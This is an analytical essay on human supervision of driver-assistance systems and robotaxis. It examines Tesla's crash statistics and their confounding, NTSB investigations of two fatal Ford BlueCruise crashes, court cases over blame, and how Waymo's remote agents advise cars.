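Some of Nordhoff's interviewees test updates. One drives each new version on the same stretches of road, stops using it if it does something really bad a few times, and tries again when the next version arrives. Others stop using FSD Beta until Tesla replaces a release they consider unsafe.

Testing a new version on a familiar route is a sensible way to find frequent errors, but it is much less likely to reveal rare ones. If the new version mishandles a junction once in 500 passes, ten test passes have about a 2% chance of revealing the error. After ten good passes, the driver may trust the new version as much as the old one, or more.

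Drivers can also find improvements difficult to interpret. One of Perry and Ammari's interviewees had a car that jerked at the gravel road to his home, so he repeatedly pressed a button that sends Tesla a recording. The car later handled the road better, and he thought his reports were the reason, but nobody told him so. Another interviewee spoke of the "latest bout" of phantom braking, as though it came and went. Perry and Ammari suggest that updates may be responsible.

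Some drivers like a car less after a change meant to make it safer or more lawful. FSD Beta used to roll slowly through some stop signs, as many Americans do. Tesla made the cars stop completely after the regulator, NHTSA, objected. Two of Nordhoff's interviewees complained that this was unnatural or held up traffic, and one used the system less as a result.

Software updates also complicate research. The Teslas in the month-long Autopilot study ran 12 software versions during the project, and Mueller and colleagues did not examine whether the updates affected how people used the system. Some of the drivers' apparent adaptation may therefore have been due to changes in the software.

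### Tesla's case

Tesla says that supervised cars crash less often, though one might expect more crashes if drivers look away more, misunderstand the car and can't keep up with its updates. Tesla's data is the strongest available evidence that supervision works, because it covers billions of miles of real driving.

The most detailed version is Tesla's *Article 39* dashboard, prepared for European regulators from whom the company wants exemptions. It compares FSD (Supervised), the current name of the system, with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, switched on. In North America, Tesla found the following differences in major collisions per mile:

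| Type of road | Major collisions with FSD |
|---|---|
| Arterial roads | 69% fewer |
| Urban collector roads | 50% fewer |
| Local access roads | 40% fewer |

Tesla also publishes how far its cars travel between major collisions. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that early in 2026 this was about 2.2 million miles for manual driving with active safety features and 855,000 without them. Tesla estimated 660,000 miles for all American drivers. The Verge Today reported a slightly earlier figure of about 5.1 million miles for FSD.

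The newest figures come from five European countries where regulators have approved Tesla's FSD. From 10 April to 26 July 2026, Tesla recorded no highway collisions in 41.9 million kilometres with FSD, compared with 88 in 429.3 million kilometres of manual driving, according to EVWire (2026). At the manual rate, FSD would have had about 8.6 collisions, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. zecar notes that the manual drivers had active safety features on, which makes the comparison fairer, but no third party has verified the data.

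These figures depend on what Tesla counts. Tesla defines a major collision mostly as one that sets off an airbag or a similar single-use device. It counts a collision as an FSD collision if the system was active at any time in the five seconds beforehand, whoever was to blame. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, approves of ignoring blame but says Tesla's criterion for a "highway" is unclear.

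The five-second window matters because a driver may switch the system off just before a crash. Federal reporting rules use about 30 seconds. Under those rules, Tesla reported 207 crashes involving its Level 2 systems in May 2026, a record, according to Electrek (2026). That count isn't adjusted for use, so it could rise simply because people use the systems more. A 30-second window will include some crashes that had nothing to do with the automation. A five-second window will probably include most of the crashes that did, but about a quarter of the closing situations in Wang and Zhou's recordings lasted longer than five seconds. A crash that falls outside the window counts as a manual-driving crash, which lowers the automated total and raises the manual one.

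The comparison with all American drivers is the weakest. Senator Markey's office points out that the average Tesla is much newer than the average American car, and newer cars of many makes have features that prevent crashes. It also objects that the national figure includes less severe crashes than Tesla's own. Tesla explains that the national figure comes from a federal survey of crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed away, and a car can need towing even if its airbags did not deploy. The federal data also had no suitable division between highways and other roads, so Tesla estimated one from the pattern in its own manually driven cars, which makes the "U.S. average" for highways partly dependent on Tesla's data.

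Tesla says the comparison within its own fleet is more valid, and this is right, because the cars are similar and the same equipment records the crashes. The comparison is still flawed because people choose when to use FSD.

### How the choice of road can look like safety

An invented example shows the effect this choice can have. Suppose that supervised and manual driving are equally safe, with 0.25 crashes per million miles on freeways and 1 per million in cities. Supervised cars do 90% of their miles on freeways, and manually driven cars do 50%.

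Supervised: 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.325 crashes per million miles

Manual: 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.625 crashes per million miles

The supervised cars seem to crash 48% less, although using the system makes no difference on either road. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the type of road, affects both when people use the system and how often they crash.

The remedy is to compare crash rates under the same conditions, and Tesla's dashboard does this for types of road. But differences in weather can still distort the comparison within one type of road. Suppose that on city streets, supervised and manual driving both have 0.5 crashes per million miles in good weather and 2 in heavy rain. If 2% of supervised miles and 20% of manual miles are in heavy rain, the overall rates are 0.53 and 0.8, so supervised driving looks 34% safer even though the two are equally safe in the same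 weather.

Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results are associations, not estimates of cause and effect. The missing controls may matter because drivers say in interviews that they switch the system off in rain, in heavy traffic and at awkward junctions. A crash that happens more than five seconds after they do so counts as manual driving. People who use FSD a lot may also differ from those who rarely or never use it.

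Confounding would still have to be very strong to explain the largest of Tesla's differences. In the rain example, even if supervised cars never drove in heavy rain, manual cars would have to drive about three-quarters of their miles in it to produce a 69% gap. Several factors together could explain more of the gap than rain alone, but it is reasonable to guess that some of the benefit is real, though we can't tell how much from these figures.

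Insurance researchers have been more cautious about partial automation in general. Mueller and colleagues, some of whom work for the IIHS, credit automatic emergency braking and lane departure warning with preventing certain types of crash. They class Level 2 systems as convenience features whose net safety benefit still needs assessing. Nordhoff also says it is unclear whether Level 2 adds any benefit beyond that of the crash-avoidance features. A car with Level 2 may also have better emergency braking than a car without it, so a difference in safety between the two may not be due to Level 2.

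### Good years and rare failures

An owner's experience is an even weaker guide. Suppose a car has a dangerous silent failure once in a million miles, and its owner drives it 10,000 miles a year. The owner has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. If the car failed one-tenth as often, the chance would be 99%. Ten years without a failure are therefore almost equally likely with either car, and most owners of the worse one would sincerely report that it had never had a dangerous failure.

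Even a company's test fleet can drive too few miles to show how often serious crashes happen. Tesla says that its engineering cars covered more than 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD. But ordinary drivers of Teslas with active safety features have one major collision per 2.2 million miles. A test fleet as safe as those drivers would have about a 70% chance of driving that distance without a major collision, so the clean record is weak evidence about serious crashes.

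Experiments have the opposite problem. They produce plenty of failures, but only because researchers create them. In simplified form, the crashes that result when a supervisor misses a failure are

crashes per mile = failures per mile × share of failures the driver misses

The Volvo experiments estimated the last term, the chance that a failure leads to a crash, at 28% for one kind of obstacle after half an hour of good driving. If such failures happened once every 10,000 miles, they would cause 28 crashes per million miles, a very high rate. If they happened once every 10 million miles, they would cause 0.028 crashes per million miles, far below the rate of major collisions in manual driving. The experiments can't establish how often such failures happen or how many other crashes the automation prevents.

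Crash rates can't separate the two terms either. Suppose every major collision, at one per 5.1 million miles, resulted from a mistake by the car that the driver failed to correct. The same crash rate could arise if the car made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers corrected 99.8% of them, or if it made one about every 5 million miles and drivers corrected none.

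## Crash investigations and court cases

Crash investigators can sometimes find out why a particular driver failed to correct a particular car, which crash rates can't show. They work backwards from one crash, using the car's recorded data, the wreckage and what witnesses remember.

The most detailed recent example is a pair of fatal crashes eight days apart in early 2024. Both involved a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, in hands-free mode. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an American agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

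### Two stopped cars at night

On 24 February 2024, a 44-year-old man was heading back to Houston in a Ford on Interstate 10 in San Antonio, following navigation directions to a charging station. An old Honda had stopped in the centre lane. Investigators never learned why, though its driver's blood alcohol was nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The Ford hit the Honda from behind, and the Honda's driver died.

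On 3 March, a 23-year-old woman using BlueCruise hit a Hyundai stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, inside a work zone, and pushed it into a Toyota. The Toyota had broken down, and the Hyundai's driver had stopped behind it to help. The drivers of both stopped cars died. One was standing beside the Hyundai and the other was getting out of it.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
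|---|---|---|
| Time of day | 9:48 pm | 3:16 am |
| Speed at impact | 74.7 mph | 72.4 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 45 mph |
| Longest possible view of the stopped car | About 12 s | About 5 s |
| Last distraction alert before impact | 8 s | 26 s |
| Time looking ahead in the last 5 s, according to the car | 1 s | 5 s |
| Braking or evasive steering by driver or car | None | None |

The San Antonio driver had plenty of time to stop. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (396 metres) away. By the earlier calculation for this speed, an attentive driver needs about 130 metres to react and stop, so he could have looked elsewhere for the first eight seconds and still stopped. The driver ahead of him, in a Chevrolet with no cruise control, changed lanes in time to avoid the same Honda.

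In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford driver looked back and forth between the central screen and the road. His three glances at the screen lasted 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and his three glances at the road lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

It is hard to tell a stopped car from a moving one in glances this short, because at night the main clue is how fast the car ahead appears to grow. It is even harder when the driver expects an empty road. The NTSB cites laboratory studies in which people could recognise a sudden hazard from less than half a second of video when half the clips contained one. When only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people given a brief view missed it in 57% of trials.

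The Philadelphia driver had less time, partly because of her speed. The road curved over a slight crest, and the Hyundai came into view about 524 feet (160 metres) away. At 71 mph, with the same assumptions as before, she needed about 120 metres to stop, which left little more than a second to spare. At the speed limit, she would have needed 59 metres and had five seconds to spare. She may have had even less time, because a car ahead of her may have blocked her view until it swerved around the stopped vehicles. That car then lost control and hit the barriers.

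She was also drunk. The NTSB estimates from a hospital test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre at the time of the crash. Pennsylvania presumes that a driver is impaired at 0.08. A laboratory also found THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis, but the result couldn't show when she had used it. The Philadelphia crash is weak evidence about supervision in general, because a drunk driver doing 72 mph in a 45 mph zone might well have hit the same cars while driving by hand.

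Neither car gave a useful warning, so both crashes began with a silent failure. In Philadelphia, the Ford's software first registered a stationary vehicle in its path 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to use it. Neither crash shows any sign of an expectation mismatch, because neither driver seems to have recognised the obstacle.

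### The 65 mph rule

BlueCruise controls the car's speed through adaptive cruise control. Ford had designed this cruise control not to slow down for a stationary vehicle when the car was going faster than 65 mph, even if the sensors had detected the vehicle. A vehicle counted as stationary if the sensors had never registered it as moving. Both Fords were going faster than 65 mph. Drivers can exceed that speed without being reckless, since the limit in San Antonio was 70 mph and hands-free BlueCruise works at up to 80 mph.

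Ford adopted the rule because, at long range, sensors can mistake a sign, an overpass or a bridge abutment for a stopped vehicle, and a car that suddenly brakes for a bridge endangers the traffic behind it. The Tesla owners who complained of phantom braking had experienced the problem Ford wanted to avoid.

But Ford's owner's manual didn't tell drivers about the rule. The manual did warn that adaptive cruise control was "not a crash warning or avoidance system". It also described automatic emergency braking, a separate feature, as able to detect stationary vehicles at any speed the car could reach, though less reliably in the dark. Ford's representatives, however, told NTSB that they would not expect systems of this generation to reach the confidence level needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed at night. A driver who had read the whole manual could reasonably have believed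 that automatic emergency braking was a backup.

Experience could also mislead a driver. When the car ahead slows to a halt at the end of a queue, the Ford has already detected it moving, so the rule doesn't apply and the Ford can slow down behind it. After fifty such stops, the driver may well conclude that the Ford stops for stopped cars. But the rule does apply to a car that broke down ten minutes ago, even though it looks much the same through the windscreen.

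The rule was simple and consistent, and Ford could have explained it in one sentence. Drivers who knew it could have predicted that, above 65 mph, they themselves would have to respond to any vehicle already stopped in the lane, and rough predictions like this make supervision easier.

The NTSB did not name the rule among the causes of either crash, and its report states that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report. The investigators interviewed neither Ford driver and could not establish how much the Philadelphia driver knew about BlueCruise. They judged the San Antonio driver to be familiar with it because he had bought the car new, it had covered more than 11,000 miles, and he spoke knowledgeably to Ford about the system. None of this would have taught him the 65 mph rule. Still, knowing the rule would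 have helped him only if he had looked up long enough to see that the Honda was stopped, or if it had made him look up more often.

### What the car counted as watching

A camera on the steering column tracked the driver's head and eyes while BlueCruise was on. The car gave an alert once the driver had looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds. At 74.7 mph, a car travels 167 metres in that time, more than an attentive driver needs to react and stop. If the driver was looking at the instrument panel, the first alert was only visual. The car added a sound three seconds later, which at that speed is 267 metres after the driver looked away.

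A 0.2-second glance at the road normally reset the alert timer. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this for the whole trip without getting an alert. That driver would be watching the road 4% of the time.

The San Antonio driver got two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second alert, the Ford was about 267 metres from the Honda, so he had roughly four seconds to spare. But the alert was about where he was looking, and gave him no reason to think anything was in the lane. During the last five seconds he never looked at the screen for more than 1.6 seconds at a time, and the software classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Counting the long glances that must have triggered the two alerts, the NTSB estimates that he looked away from the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

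In Philadelphia, the software recorded that the driver was looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. The camera took a single picture, two seconds before impact. It shows her left hand around a dark, rectangular object, probably a phone, near the top of the steering wheel. Phone records show no call or text at that moment, but she could have been using an app, and investigators could not examine the phone.

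Investigators tested whether the camera could have missed a phone. In a parked Mach-E, a man of similar height to the driver sat in the same position and looked at various markers and at a phone resting near the top of the wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, whether it was upright or sideways, the software recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. When he looked at the same part of the wheel without a phone there, the software correctly recorded that his eyes were off the road. The camera faces the driver from below the top of the wheel, so it can't see anything held between the wheel and the windscreen. The test had only one participant. It showed that the system could mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road, which is a serious flaw, but it didn't show that the Philadelphia driver was reading her phone.

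Ford's monitor was not unusually bad. Two American testing organisations had rated BlueCruise favourably against other carmakers' systems, and the NTSB considers a camera better than relying only on a steering-wheel sensor. But it has still asked Ford to correct both flaws in new cars.

### What the investigators called the cause

NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, it attributed that failure to distraction, likely by the navigation system, due to overreliance on the automation. The Ford's inability to detect and respond to the Honda contributed, as did the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, NTSB attributed the failure to the effects of alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, and to distraction, likely by the phone, again due to overreliance. The driver's speed and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without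 the car's speed-limit system also contributed.

That system, called Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control, adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but the driver can leave it off or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. In the Philadelphia work zone, that setting would have allowed up to 65 mph, which is still fast but no longer above the threshold at which the cruise control stops responding to stationary vehicles.

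The NTSB named the driver's failure as the probable cause, but all six of its new recommendations are for Ford or the federal government. The headline of its announcement cited overreliance (NTSB, 2026), while the agency's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that manufacturers and regulators must make the technology safe for everyone on the road. These positions are compatible because the driver's inattention may explain a crash even though changing the car is the more practical way to prevent the next one.

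The agency also does not assign fault when it determines a probable cause, and American law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

### Fog, glare and red lights

NHTSA, the road-safety regulator, can order a recall, which the NTSB cannot. NHTSA has examined more crashes and near misses involving Tesla's FSD than the NTSB has, but usually in less detail.

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes in poor visibility in which drivers got alerts only just before impact. The investigation started with four crashes, including one in which a Tesla killed a pedestrian. By 2026 it covered nine crashes and about 3.2 million cars, and NHTSA had upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall.

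Fog should be one of the easier limits to predict, because the driver can see it even if the software doesn't recognise it. A driver who knows that the system works poorly in fog can take over before anything goes wrong. Glare is harder to predict, because low sun may affect a camera on the windscreen more than it affects a driver using a sun visor. The driver may see the road well and have no reason to suspect that the camera's view is impaired.

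In October 2025, NHTSA opened a second investigation into FSD, this time for breaking traffic laws. Teslas had driven through red lights, turned from the wrong lane, and entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. NHTSA started with 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, and had about 80 by December 2025. Opening an investigation doesn't mean NHTSA has found the cars defective, and reports from drivers can't show how often such errors happen per mile.

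Several drivers complained that the car had given no sign that it was about to run the light. They may have had very little time to work this out themselves. A car that approaches a red light at 40 mph (17.9 metres per second) and normally slows gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, would start braking about 64 metres from the line. With the same reaction time and hard braking as before, an attentive driver needs about 50 metres to stop. Once the car has passed its usual braking point, the driver therefore has 14 metres, or 0.8 seconds, to decide whether it is going to stop. A driver who takes longer will stop beyond the line, though perhaps still short of the crossing traffic.

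Some of these errors were repeatable. NHTSA noted a junction in Maryland where several Teslas had made the same mistake, and said that Tesla had since taken action there. Errors that recur in one place are among the easiest for local drivers to learn to expect, but a visitor would have no warning.

### When the override does the damage

A timely override would probably have helped in all the crashes described so far, but overriding the system doesn't always help. In 2026, a Tesla drove into a house in Texas in a fatal crash. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) reports the NTSB's finding that the driver had overridden the system. NHTSA is also investigating the crash.

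That finding rules out the simplest account of such a crash, in which the software drove into a house and the human failed to stop it. It doesn't establish what went wrong, because a driver might override a system deliberately, by mistake, or to correct something it has just done. It also doesn't show what the car would have done if the driver hadn't intervened.

Carmakers have good reasons to make overriding easy. In the Ford, for example, a driver can override automatic emergency braking by steering or pressing the accelerator. This lets the driver avoid a collision if the car brakes for a shadow with a lorry close behind. But a driver who presses the accelerator by mistake also overrides the braking.

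Harmful overrides add a term to the earlier formula for crashes that result from missed failures:

crashes per mile = failures per mile × share the driver misses + needless overrides per mile × share that cause a crash

The second term could matter even if it is tiny for each override. Suppose a driver takes over needlessly once every 10 miles, and one in a million of these takeovers causes a major collision. The takeovers would then cause 0.1 major collisions per million miles, about half the rate that Tesla reports for FSD. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones. Still, telling drivers to intervene whenever they are in doubt adds risk, which grows as the software improves and more interventions become unnecessary.

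### The crashes that did not happen

The NTSB has found that driver inattention due to overreliance on the automation was among the probable causes of every Level 2 crash it has investigated. In the first, near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

These cases are weaker evidence that people can't supervise these systems than they appear, because investigators see only the errors that drivers failed to correct. The pattern would be similar even if most people could supervise them. If a car made 1,000 dangerous errors and its drivers corrected 990, investigators would have 10 crashes to study. If the drivers corrected only 500, there would be 500 crashes. Either way, the driver would have failed in 100% of the crashes. The recordings of takeovers collected from openpilot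 users had the opposite gap, since they contained only drivers who did act.

A driver who brakes in time usually drives on without reporting it. Some drivers do complain to NHTSA, for example that they had to stop the car from running a red light. But people are more likely to report a frightening near miss than a routine correction, so the complaints don't show how often drivers correct the system in time.

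A manufacturer may also not know that a crash has happened. Ford learned about the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from a post the driver had written on an owners' forum. It learned about the Philadelphia crash after a month, when the NTSB contacted the company.

NTSB concluded that an attentive driver could have identified the Honda and at least begun to avoid it. This is surely right, and two drivers on those roads did swerve around the same stopped vehicles, though one of them then crashed. But judging the driver by this standard is a problem, because the conclusion doesn't establish whether people can keep paying attention mile after mile.

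Case reports are much better at showing how a failure can happen than at showing whether Level 2 makes driving safer overall, which requires comparing groups of cars. One crash revealed the 65 mph rule, and one man with a phone showed that the monitor could be fooled. For overall safety, NTSB cites a comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which found that Nissans and BMWs with Level 2 did not crash less than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. Those cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the result may not hold for newer ones.

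### The Uber operator and the Tesla driver

Courts do have to assign blame, and two cases show how differently it can fall.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and a safety monitor sat behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to bicycle to unknown object, and never predicted her path correctly.

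Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, to avoid reacting to false alarms. By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid her. It sounded an alert and began to slow down 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking while its software was driving. As with Ford's 65 mph rule, engineers had reduced false alarms by making the car less responsive, and relied on a person to react when the car didn't.

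The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators as contributing factors. Uber had recently gone from two operators per car to one, so nobody else in the car could notice that she wasn't watching the road.

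In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with Herzberg's relatives.

The second case began in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019. A man driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign and a flashing red light at a T-junction and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the parked vehicle, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

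The driver had his foot on the accelerator, which stopped Autopilot's cruise control from braking. Tesla argued that he had therefore overridden the system and was solely to blame. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The driver accepted that he was at fault, but testified that he had believed the car would brake for an obstacle.

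In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensatory damages at $129 million, with Tesla's share about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. Tesla said it would appeal.

The jury assigned the driver twice as much responsibility as Tesla but still held Tesla liable for about $243 million. The verdict shows that a carmaker can't count on a driver's admitted negligence, or even an accidental override, to avoid liability. But this was one verdict on a 2019 car, and other juries may decide differently.

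### The moral crumple zone

The Uber case in particular raises a concern that the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. People misattribute responsibility to whoever was closest to the controls, even if that person had little control over what happened. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which public accounts focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the automation that had confused them.

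One could reply that these drivers had agreed to watch the road. Ford tells drivers in its manual, "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times." Nobody made the San Antonio driver use BlueCruise, and the car had twice alerted him to look up in the half minute before the crash. Uber was paying its operator to watch. These people also did not lack control in the sense Elish means, because each had a brake pedal and, by the NTSB's account, enough time for an attentive person to act. Streaming a television show is a choice, unlike losing focus after an hour of monotony.

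I think this reply succeeds against the claim that the operators were scapegoats.

The reply shows that these operators were partly at fault, but not that they deserved most of the blame. People can only agree to a duty they understand, and a Mach-E owner couldn't learn from the manual that above 65 mph the cruise control would not slow for a car stopped in the lane. In a survey that NTSB cites, the share of owners who were comfortable treating their Level 2 system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across three manufacturers. Differences that large probably depend partly on how companies design and market these systems, as well as on who buys them.

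Blaming one party more also doesn't require blaming another less. The Uber operator's choice to watch a show doesn't make it any more sensible to have relied on one unsupervised person for emergency braking. Companies could have known from decades of research that some of the people they relied on would stop watching.

The agreement to watch was between the driver and the company, and Herzberg, Benavides Leon and the drivers of the stopped cars had no part in it. Even if a driver accepted all the blame for a crash, the company would still owe other road users a car that is reasonably safe with the drivers the company can expect.

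## Safety monitors and remote operators of driverless cars

Companies still keep people on duty to assist driverless cars. The Uber test car that crashed in 2018 had a safety monitor behind the wheel, with all of a driver's controls. In later robotaxis, the person on duty may sit in the passenger seat or in an office on another continent, usually with fewer controls.

### What each person can see and do

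| | What they see | What they can command | How soon it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor in the cabin | The road itself | Steering and braking from the driver's seat, little more than a stop from the passenger seat | A second or two, if the monitor is watching |
| Remote assistance (Waymo) | Images from a car that has asked for help | An answer or a suggested path, which the car may refuse | Seconds after the car asks |
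| Remote driving (Tesla) | Video from a car that needs help | Steering and speed, up to 10 mph | Only once the car has stopped or nearly stopped |

Only the monitor in the cabin could act within the two seconds or so that the driver had in the earlier motorway example.

Electrek reports that Tesla moved the supervisor from the driver's seat to the passenger seat when it launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. A person there can't reach the pedals and can only grab the wheel from the side. Riders' videos showed touchscreen commands for pulling over and for stopping in the lane. Monitors often kept a hand on the door-release button, and observers guessed that it worked as an emergency stop.

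A stop command helps only when stopping is the right response. If the car has started to turn across oncoming traffic, stopping may leave it in the way. Giving the command may also take longer than pressing a brake pedal. If finding a button on a screen adds half a second (an assumption), a car at 30 mph travels another 7 metres.

Tesla later put Austin monitors back in the driver's seat for trips that included motorways, which gave them the same controls as a Level 2 driver. In January 2026 it began running some cars with no monitor. But it still uses supervisors elsewhere, including in some Cybercabs, its purpose-built robotaxis. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes supervised Cybercabs with steering wheels and brake pedals in Austin and three other cities.

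### Nine crashes in half a million miles

Tesla reported nine crashes in Austin between July and November 2025, over roughly 500,000 miles. Jacobs, in *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, compares this rate of one crash per 55,000 miles with estimates for human drivers of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash per 200,000 miles when unreported crashes are included.

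Nine crashes are too few to measure the rate precisely. If crashes happen independently and at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over this distance runs from about 4.1 to 17.1.

500,000 / 17.1 ≈ 29,000 miles per crash

500,000 / 4.1 ≈ 122,000 miles per crash

The true rate could therefore be about half or twice the reported one. Even the better figure is worse than both human estimates, but the comparison is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies must report collisions that few drivers would mention to the police. Loynds lists a Tesla that touched an SUV at 0.4 mph and another that was rear-ended.

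By mid-January 2026, Tesla's total had reached 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles (Grzelewski, 2026, *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole*). The same calculation gives a range of 34,000 to 105,000 miles per crash. This range is narrower than the earlier one, but it is no fairer to Tesla.

None of these figures show how much the monitors helped, because the counts leave out crashes that monitors prevented. Comparing the monitored cars with the driverless ones doesn't reliably show this either. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles up to September 2026, or about one per 83,000 miles. That is a lower crash rate than the monitored cars had, but the difference is small enough to be chance, and Tesla had months to improve the software before it removed any monitors.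 Fifteen of the 24 crashes happened in August and September, so the recent crash rate may be higher than the average.

### How a Waymo asks for help

In February 2026, Senator Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. His office published the replies in one file, which opens with *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) and includes a letter from Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations.

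According to McNamara's letter, the car starts each request. It sends a question when its software finds a situation ambiguous, sometimes even when it could confidently continue without an answer. The system assigns the question to a free agent with the right certification. About 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time, roughly half in the United States and half in the Philippines. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts the fleet at 3,000 cars.

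Waymo explained in 2024 that its remote agents can see live images from the car's exterior cameras and a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, told Markey that its agents can also see what the car intends to do next, which helps them predict its behavior.

Some of the software's questions to remote agents need only a yes or no, while others call for a suggested path around an obstacle. Waymo says agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average. Little of that is network delay, which is typically 0.15 seconds each way for American centres and 0.25 seconds for those abroad. The software keeps driving while it waits, and it resolves the vast majority of its questions before an agent answers.

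If a remote agent does answer, the software treats the answer as advice. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to ride into the car's path. Treating the answer as advice is sensible because the car's sensors have a more current view than the agent, who saw the scene through cameras moments earlier. It also offers some protection if an intruder gets into the network and sends a dangerous suggestion.

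Waymo told Markey it had never used remote driving on the road. Its closest equivalent is a tool for moving a car that has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent in the United States can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles, until it leaves the lane. Waymo said nobody had used the tool outside training.

### When the advice is wrong

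On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children on the other side of the road. The bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required the car to wait. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. These are preliminary findings from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

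*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this incident as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars will ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified for at least some kinds of advice. A car can check a suggested path for cyclists, but an operator's answer to a question that the car's software could not answer with confidence is much harder for the car to check.

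Markey's office also suggests that a slow connection or the lack of an American driving licence may have contributed. Both are unlikely, because the agent who made the error was in Michigan. Network delay also matters less to an agent answering a question than to someone steering remotely. Waymo's foreign centres add about a fifth of a second to a round trip, while reading the question and examining the scene takes seconds.

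### Supervision or consultation?

In Sheridan and Hennessy's account, a supervisor monitors a machine and intervenes when necessary. Waymo's agents do neither, so "consultation" describes their work better than "supervision." Waymo told Markey that it does not expect its agents to identify when a car needs intervention. The agents could hardly watch the whole fleet, since 3,000 cars shared among 70 people is about 43 cars each.

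Remote agents who respond only when the car asks for help avoid the vigilance problem, but they give no protection against a failure the car does not detect. The car has no reason to ask for help, so the agent does not know about the hazard and can't help to avoid it. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo travelling at 17 mph braked but still hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the remote agent called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb.

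Agents still have considerable influence over cars that request help. The agent in Austin could not brake in an emergency, but the agent's advice could lead a correctly stopped car to break the law. An agent who only advises the car needs to understand the scene well but does not need to react within a second.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff help, so it is unknown how much driverless cars depend on this advice. Waymo argues that the number of requests would mislead people because its cars resolve most requests without an answer. This is a fair objection to publishing only that number, but Waymo could also publish how often an answer changes what a car does.

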